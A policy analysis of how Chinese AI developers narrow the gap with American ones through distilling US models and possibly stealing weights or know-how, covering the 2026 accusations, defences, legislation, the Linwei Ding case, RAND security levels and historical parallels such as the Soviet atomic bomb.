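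The developer starts with a student it has already trained on ordinary text. It chooses questions in an area where the student needs to improve, such as coding, and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. The student still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of good solutions to hard problems. If the teacher's answers include its written reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model.

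AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a teacher model can also clean a developer's training data or grade the student model's attempts.

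Distillation gives the copier much less than stealing a model's weights would. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without training anything, while a distiller gets only the model's answers and still needs a model of its own and the chips to train it. Toner, who heads the Georgetown research centre CSET, therefore describes distillation in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) as a way to speed up or skip some phases of development.

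Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster Gemini Flash, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for distilling its models. The dispute is over distilling a rival's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A company that ignores these terms breaks a contract, but lawyers haven't settled whether it also steals a trade secret.

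### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 letter, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes the letter. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was responsible.

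The most detailed disclosure followed on 23 February, when Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. The table applies this per-exchange range to each company.

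| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | AI agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding agents, use of software tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, made only about 1% of the exchanges. CNAS argues that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1. The comparison is misleading for DeepSeek, whose share was probably smaller than R1's fine-tuning dataset. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

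The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in memorandum NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, but announced no sanctions. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

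Chinese regulators were more conciliatory in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*).

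Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

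### Dates in the advisory that don't fit

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve teachers came out later:

- Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and the two Gemini 2.5 previews followed that spring.
- Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May and Grok 4 in July.
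- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

None of these could have helped to train the original R1. The last three also came out after the period the agencies give. The most charitable explanation is that the agencies were counting later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. If so, the list may be good evidence that DeepSeek used American models that year, but it is little evidence of how the company made the R1 that alarmed Washington in January.

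Other evidence does concern the original. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also on the list and were available in time. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. Buying that data would barely change the figure. The range for DeepSeek's use of Claude tops out at 4 billion tokens, which would cost $60,000 at an illustrative price of $15 per million. Producing data of the same quality without a teacher model could have cost far more.

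The allegation about Kimi K3 has a similar problem. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. The agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but neither claim is easy to check from outside.

### How much capability the student gains

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, although she accepts that it helps Chinese companies.

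CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep distilling if it weren't worth the cost. That is true, but it is weak evidence that distillation helps much, because distillation is so cheap. At $15 per million tokens, even MiniMax's campaign would have cost at most about $5 million, which a modest improvement would justify.

Properly measuring the effect of distilled data would require training the same large model twice, once with the data and once without it. CNAS points out that no outsider has the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments give some idea of the effect. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares those models with R1.

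| Model | Active weights | Competition maths (AIME) | Easier maths (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

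Even the 7-billion-weight student nearly matches R1 on the easier maths problems, but it is far behind on science. Science questions require more factual knowledge, and a small model has less room to store it. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are also distilled, tend to be weak at recalling facts too. A student can therefore score almost as well as its teacher on a popular test but be much worse in general use.

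These student models could also learn from R1's reasoning, which it displays in full. Many American companies hide their models' reasoning, so a company that distils those models probably learns less from each answer.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a laboratory's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks, though the gain is less than tenfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so it must account for only part of that gain.

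Suppose the leader has ten times as much compute as the rival, and distillation makes the rival's compute go three times further. The effective gap falls from a factor of 10 to about 3.3. By the simple calculation used earlier, the lag falls from about thirteen months to between six and seven.

DeepSeek's researchers reportedly forecast that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine without distillation. The extra three to six months corresponds to a 1.7- to 3-fold difference in effective compute. This figure comes from applying a rough model to a forecast, but it roughly agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. Distillation would then help about as much as a year of ordinary algorithmic progress.

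The delay at Z.AI also suggests that American safeguards against distillation have a real but limited effect. According to The Business Times, they are part of the reason Z.AI's 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 missed its November release, and the new rule on overseas compute could push it into 2027. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. This release suggests that the company does not depend entirely on the outputs of American models.

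### What the student must learn for itself

Imitation is only an early stage of training a reasoning model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths or coding problems. The developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely, and repeats the process many times.

Another model's answers can greatly reduce the computing needed to begin this stage, but they can't replace it, because the model being trained has to learn from its own mistakes and successes. Suppose that model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training on a few thousand worked solutions raises its success rate to one in 20, each success takes 500 times fewer attempts. Getting from one in 20 to nine in ten still takes a great deal of training on the developer's own chips.

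DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, cites this experiment to argue that Chinese progress would continue without American models to distil, though the method was less efficient and the model somewhat erratic. Beren works at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils other models. He thinks that the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and checking the answers reliably, and that a laboratory has to solve those itself.

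A teacher model can grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude this way. But Lambert thinks the number of samples was too small to have had much effect, and that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way at scale. He also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. In his view, distillation matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

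Chinese companies could also pay people to write the worked solutions. American laboratories spend billions of dollars on data from human experts through companies such as Scale and Mercor. China's expert-data industry is smaller, which CNAS takes as a sign that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Beren replies that China has plenty of experts and that its laboratories distil because it's cheaper. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data. If so, distillation mainly saves money and time, and a government could replace much of it by paying for data.

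### Close behind, but not ahead

A laggard can distil a model only after the leader has made it available, and then it has to collect the model's answers and train on them. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company needs another three months to train its own, the Chinese company is six months behind on the day it finishes. Better distillation can't remove that delay. The leader can lengthen it by keeping its best models private or offering them only to selected customers.

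A distilled model can still beat the model it learned from at particular tasks. Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself chose. But a laboratory surpasses the model it distilled through its own training and research, which take compute.

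One objection is that if distillation lets the laggard catch up with less compute, it can spend the compute it saves on original work and might overtake the leader that way. CNAS makes the first half of this argument, and Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation gives the copier a better starting point for its next models.

Writing the answers takes little compute. At two operations per active weight for each token, a model as large as Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would need about 7 × 10²² operations to write 325 billion tokens, the top estimate for MiniMax's campaign. That is less than 1% of the compute DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, a rival that avoided generating the answers itself would save the equivalent of about 7% of V4-Pro's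 training compute.

A laboratory could save much more by avoiding failed experiments. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and uses 5 for original research. The laggard has 1 unit and uses 0.8 to catch up, leaving 0.2 for original research. If distillation halves the compute needed to catch up, the laggard has 0.6 left. This triples its compute for original research, but the leader still uses more than eight times as much.

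The objection is partly right. Distillation makes it less expensive to try risky, unusual methods, and one of them could succeed, though distillation doesn't make that likely. Epoch AI also finds that MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so distillation hasn't freed them from most research costs. Some laboratories might instead do less research of their own. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

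Distillation is better suited to spreading AI through an economy, where a lag of several months matters little. Reuters reported on documents in which Beijing encourages companies to distil large models into small, cheap ones for manufacturing, but doesn't tell them to use American models as the source.

### Defences and their costs

American companies look for accounts that send large numbers of similar questions, and they check the identity of some customers more carefully. Many of these companies also hide their models' reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from making certain edits to the earlier part of a conversation with Claude, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

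These measures also affect honest customers. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for them to see why it gave a wrong answer, and some developers have legitimate reasons to edit a conversation. Toner warns that many possible defences would flag ordinary use by mistake. If 1,000 of a million accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers.

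That makes one of the agencies' recommendations risky. They advise companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training. An innocent customer under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it. A customer whose account is blocked at least knows about it and can appeal.

Companies could identify distillers more accurately if they shared information, but they worry that competition law forbids it. Some cloud companies also promise not to show customers' questions to the model's developer, and breaking that promise would somewhat reduce privacy for all their customers. Even if companies blocked distillation completely, Chinese laboratories could still learn from one another. Once one of them has distilled an American model and published the weights of the resulting model, the others can train on its outputs.

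### Legislation and sanctions

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- **Investigation.** The government would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied their fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names.
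- **Trade restrictions.** Officials would have to decide whether to put those companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.
- **Sanctions.** The president could freeze the companies' American assets but would not have to.

The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Its supporters may attach it to the annual defence bill. A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have the government's standards agency write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

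The president could impose sanctions without a new law. Zhou found that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Sanctions would also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and cloud companies would have to screen more of their customers.

Putting a company on the Entity List may not stop it from distilling, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat an AI model's answers as an export that needs a licence. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military, but according to the September advisory, it had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

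## Stealing model weights and trade secrets

A laggard that steals from the leader can get a model's weights, even before the model's release, or learn how the leader built it. The potential gain is much larger than from distillation, which provides only the answers of models that the leader has made available. The gain still depends on how much compute the laggard has.

### What there is to steal

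Of the things a rival could steal, a model's weights are the quickest to put to use. The American research organisation RAND points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has the weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture to run the model, and might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief can also use the model to train another one, and the owner can't block the thief's accounts or hide the model's reasoning. The thief could also convert the model to a design that suits its own chips, as the SpikingBrain researchers did with Alibaba's Qwen.

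Stolen know-how takes longer to use than stolen weights, but it stays useful for longer. It includes training methods, model designs and ways of preparing data, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. The paper argues that a good insight can be worth more than any single model, because a developer can apply it to successive generations of models. It also warns that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

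Suppose the leader has six times the laggard's compute and secret methods that are a year ahead. If a year of progress triples what a chip can achieve, the leader's advantage in effective compute is 18 to 1. By the simple calculation used earlier, the laggard is about sixteen months behind. Stealing all those methods would cut the ratio to 6 to 1 and the lag to about ten months. The laggard would also avoid running the experiments that produced the methods. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) notes that experiments use most of the compute at many leading developers.

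Designs for chips and data centres are the third target, and some would help China more than others. A processor designed for TSMC's factories would need extensive changes before SMIC could manufacture it, and China would still lack the high-bandwidth memory to go with it. Network designs and the software that makes thousands of chips work together would be more useful, because China is joining many weak chips. The MetaX chips that trained SpikingBrain achieved 23% of their rated speed. If better software raised that to 40%, the same chips would do 1.7 times as much work.

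| Target | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One finished model, ready to run | Chips for inference |
| Know-how | Better training for several generations of models | Chips for training, data and skilled engineers |
| Chip designs | Years of design work | Factories and memory that can match the design |
| Network designs and cluster software | More work from existing chips | Engineers to adapt them to different hardware |

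### When an attempt pays for itself

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte whether its training cost $50 million or $5 billion. Bigger training budgets usually produce bigger models, but file size grows more slowly than cost. If a developer increases the number of weights and the amount of training text by the same factor, a hundred times as much compute yields only ten times as many weights. An expensive race therefore makes each terabyte of weights more valuable.

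On cost saving alone, an attempt at theft is worthwhile if

cost of the attempt < chance of success × training cost saved

If a model cost $5 billion to train and one theft attempt in ten succeeded, a thief could spend up to $500 million per attempt and still break even on average. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, the limit would be only $7.8 million at the same odds.

States can afford such sums. RAND cites estimates that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. It adds that a state with established hacking teams pays much less for one more operation than it spent developing its capabilities, because it can reuse the same people and tools.

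The $500 million break-even is too high, however, because the laggard wouldn't otherwise have to spend $5 billion. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a laggard that waited seven months could train an equally good model for about $2.6 billion, which lowers the break-even to $260 million. If distillation makes compute go three times further, it might reduce the training cost to $0.9 billion and the break-even to about $90 million, which would still pay for a serious operation.

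In a race, theft is attractive mainly because it saves time. A company that only wants to sell a cheap chatbot can wait seven months, but a government that believes a short lead could become permanent would pay far more than the training cost to avoid waiting. Export controls also make theft more attractive, because a country that can't buy enough chips at any price to train a model may have no other way to get it.

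China also risks retaliation if it is caught stealing a leading model. Washington could cut off Chinese companies' remaining access to foreign data centres or impose broad sanctions. But the threat deters China less as Washington restricts access for other reasons, because China then has less to lose.

### How many copies a thief can run

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the owner's file but not the owner's supply of chips. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them, or 16 to leave some room for the text it is processing. The table is based on ChinaTalk's figures and the assumption that China and the rest of the world each devote a tenth of their compute to the stolen model. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are counted as China's.

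| | Compute, in H100-equivalents | A tenth of it | Copies at 16 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.8 million | 280,000 | 17,500 |
| Rest of the world | 17.2 million | 1,720,000 | 107,500 |

Each copy can serve many users at once, but the ratio is still about six to one. Without its rented chips, China could run only about 11,000 copies. These numbers are rough because H100-equivalents measure processing power, while memory determines how many copies fit.

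Whether 17,500 copies are enough depends on their purpose. Mahmood worries about military planning, surveillance and cyber-attacks, and an intelligence agency could do a lot of harm with a few hundred copies. Offering the model to a billion people would take far more copies and make the theft hard to hide. Theft is therefore much less useful for spreading AI through the economy, which seems to be Beijing's main aim. Chinese companies already have good open-weight models for that, which they can use without risking sanctions.

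### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but the advantage it brings is temporary. Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months, so China would gain about seven months by stealing a model on the day of its release, or ten by stealing it three months earlier. By then, China's own models would be as good, and the American company would have moved on to newer ones.

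To keep up, the thief would have to steal each new generation of models. If each attempt independently had a one in ten chance of success, the chance of stealing three generations in a row would be one in a thousand. But the attempts might not be independent. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and a thief with that kind of access could take several models.

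A thief would also learn little from the weights about how the developer made them. They don't include the training data, the practice tasks for reinforcement learning or the records of failed experiments. A laggard could study the model and train it further, but it would still need its own research programme to produce a successor. Stealing both the weights and the know-how would be most useful, but few outsiders could get both.

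### If the stolen model can do AI research

The missing know-how would matter less if the stolen model could rediscover it. A model that can design experiments, write the code and interpret the results would help the thief build the next model, much as a research staff would.

The size of that staff would depend on compute. Suppose both sides use copies of the same model as researchers, and the leader has six times as many copies. Six times as many researchers rarely make progress six times as fast, because they duplicate work and wait for one another's results. If speed grows with the square root of their number, the leader's research is about 2.4 times as fast. The leader then makes as much progress in six months as the thief makes in about fifteen, so a thief that started level would need another nine months to reach the point the leader had reached after six.

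The square root is only an assumption, and it may overstate the thief's progress. Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a side short of compute has to choose between running more researchers and running more experiments. Theft would still be well worth it, because without it the laggard would have fewer copies of a weaker model and the gap would widen faster. Automated research therefore makes theft more valuable and the compute gap more important.

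### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an American AI company involved designs rather than weights. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's TPU chips, its systems of graphics chips, the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

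Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he would adapt Google's designs to make a supercomputer for AI. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

The government's experts testified at the trial that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. That process had taken Google more than ten years. Much of the material concerned the networks and software that China most needs for its own large clusters. But the prosecution had an interest in making the documents sound valuable, and engineers would have had to adapt them to chips that work differently from Google's.

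On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria let the theft convictions stand. Unlike economic espionage, theft of trade secrets doesn't require a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

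On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts his fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

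In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

Mahmood, who testified four months before the espionage ruling, presented the case as an example of how Chinese operatives steal American technology. It now looks more like the work of an ambitious founder. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes Ding seem less of a threat, but it raises doubts about Google's security, since a disorganised employee took thousands of pages over almost a year. The convictions are for taking the documents, so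 they don't show whether any Chinese company used them.

### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe such thefts happen regularly, citing a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, but did not name a model that had been stolen.

The known leaks have more ordinary explanations. Someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. According to RAND, at least one of these models, and arguably both, was among the most capable of its time.

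In other incidents, the attackers did not obtain model weights or had no known link to a state. The article *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's account. Querying a model is very different from having its weights, but the incident shows how outside suppliers can weaken a company's defences. Mahmood also describes a Chinese espionage group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's employees.

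The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never learns of most attacks by the most capable states. A spy agency that had stolen a model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might not know about the theft or might not want to tell its investors.

The behaviour of Chinese laboratories is somewhat better evidence. If they regularly received American weights, they would have little need to send millions of questions to Claude through fraudulent accounts, and their best models would probably not trail American ones by several months. This counts against frequent theft for the benefit of companies, but it counts much less against theft by an intelligence agency that keeps the model for its own use.

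### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that a company at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies |
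| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. Both figures are informed guesses, because companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check. If they are right, the companies aren't yet ready for a determined attempt by China, and the one-in-ten chance in the break-even calculation could be too low.

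A company may be able to protect its weights better than its know-how, because it can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important ideas, including the transformer's attention mechanism, are simple enough to leak in a casual conversation. They mainly recommend dividing up information so that few employees know the whole method. At the two highest levels, companies would also need isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

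Strict security slows research. Suppose it slows the leader by 10%, or about 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. The security is then worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 17 percentage points. But a single company might still refuse it, because the company would lose ground to its American competitors while the whole country benefited.

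Vetting also shrinks the pool of talent. Mahmood estimates that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and argues that Chinese law obliges Chinese citizens to help their country's intelligence services. But a Chinese degree is not evidence of spying, and a laboratory that excluded everyone who had one would lose more than a third of its leading researchers. Some of them would probably take their knowledge to China legally.

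A race makes these decisions harder. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argues for level 5 security once models can greatly speed up AI research. If a rival could immediately steal such a model, its developer couldn't slow down to make it safe without risking being overtaken. Level 5 security takes years to build, so a company would need to start before it had such a model.

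### The theft in "AI 2027"

The best-known forecast of weight theft is "AI 2027", a fictional month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, China begins to nationalise its AI research in 2026 and gathers its chips in one guarded zone. In February 2027, its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of the fictional American company OpenBrain. Agent-2 is already speeding up OpenBrain's research, so China can use the stolen model to help build the next one as well as use it as a product.

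The theft is set two months from now, so it can't yet be checked against events. Several of the conditions leading up to it are easier to check.

| Condition | In the scenario | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the world's AI compute | About 12% | About 14% with rented chips, 9% without |
| China's lag | About six months | Seven months on average since 2023 |
| Security at the leading American company | About level 3 | Level 2 to 3, by outside estimates |
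| Chinese AI research | Largely under state control | Competing companies, with small state stakes |
| Chinese chips | Concentrated in one zone | Spread over many companies and provinces |

The scenario's predictions about both sides' resources and American security held up well, but they were easier to make because they mostly assumed that the situation in early 2025 would continue. Its predictions about Beijing's response were less accurate. China has not nationalised its laboratories or pooled their chips, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba still give away most of their best models. A government that hasn't taken those steps may be less likely to risk a major theft, although an intelligence agency could attempt one without them.

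The concentration of chips also makes the fictional theft more useful. If China's compute were spread over dozens of companies, it would have to take chips from paying customers to run a large staff of AI researchers, or share the stolen weights so widely that someone might leak them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the scenario's security forecast as an attempt to quantify the effects of theft, but don't attempt this themselves. The effects depend heavily on how fast models can improve one another, and no one has yet measured that for a laboratory with a stolen model and a sixth of its rival's compute.

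## What earlier technology races show

Historians and economists have studied earlier competitors that were behind in a technology race and stole, copied or changed their method, though nobody has measured the value of a stolen frontier model. Five cases cover most of the responses open to China.

| Case | What the laggard lacked | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1942–49 | Uranium and a nuclear industry | Copying the American design and building the industry at any cost |
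| Soviet computers, from the late 1960s | A family of compatible machines with shared software | Copying IBM's System/360 |
| East German industry, 1970–89 | Western technology, which was under embargo | Spying on a large scale |
| Soviet response to American missile defence, 1983–91 | Space weapons like those the United States planned | Imitation at first, then cheap countermeasures |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | Leadership in computer design | A new kind of computer, built for logic |

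### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists understood early on how an atomic bomb might work. Two of them calculated in an unpublished paper that about 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough, according to David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most of this research. After the war, the Soviet Union was mainly short of uranium and the plants to process it.

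Espionage supplied much of the design of the first Soviet bomb. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it for about a year, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Fuchs reported that plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which would set off a simple bomb too early. This was new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium of their own to test. To avoid this problem, the Americans had designed a bomb that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium very quickly. Under pressure to work fast, the Soviet scientists copied the American design.

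Soviet scientists still had to produce the plutonium. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that producing fissile material is most of the work of making a bomb, and that they had to solve most of those problems themselves. They were also short of uranium ore. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) reports that a trust run by General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which by one account saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Large deposits were found in the Soviet zone of Germany the following year.

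According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project in some way in 1951. About half of them mined or looked for uranium, and a third worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. The country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the Second World War. Prisoners did much of the project's manual labour.

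Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb program range from six months to about three years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, says that without intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, rather than by August 1949, when it tested one.

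Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much spying helped the Soviet bomb project, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work independently. This was partly because they didn't fully trust the stolen information, and partly because few of them knew about it. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had to present what he learned from spies as his own ideas. A Chinese laboratory with stolen training methods might also end up repeating the work if it had to hide where the methods came from.

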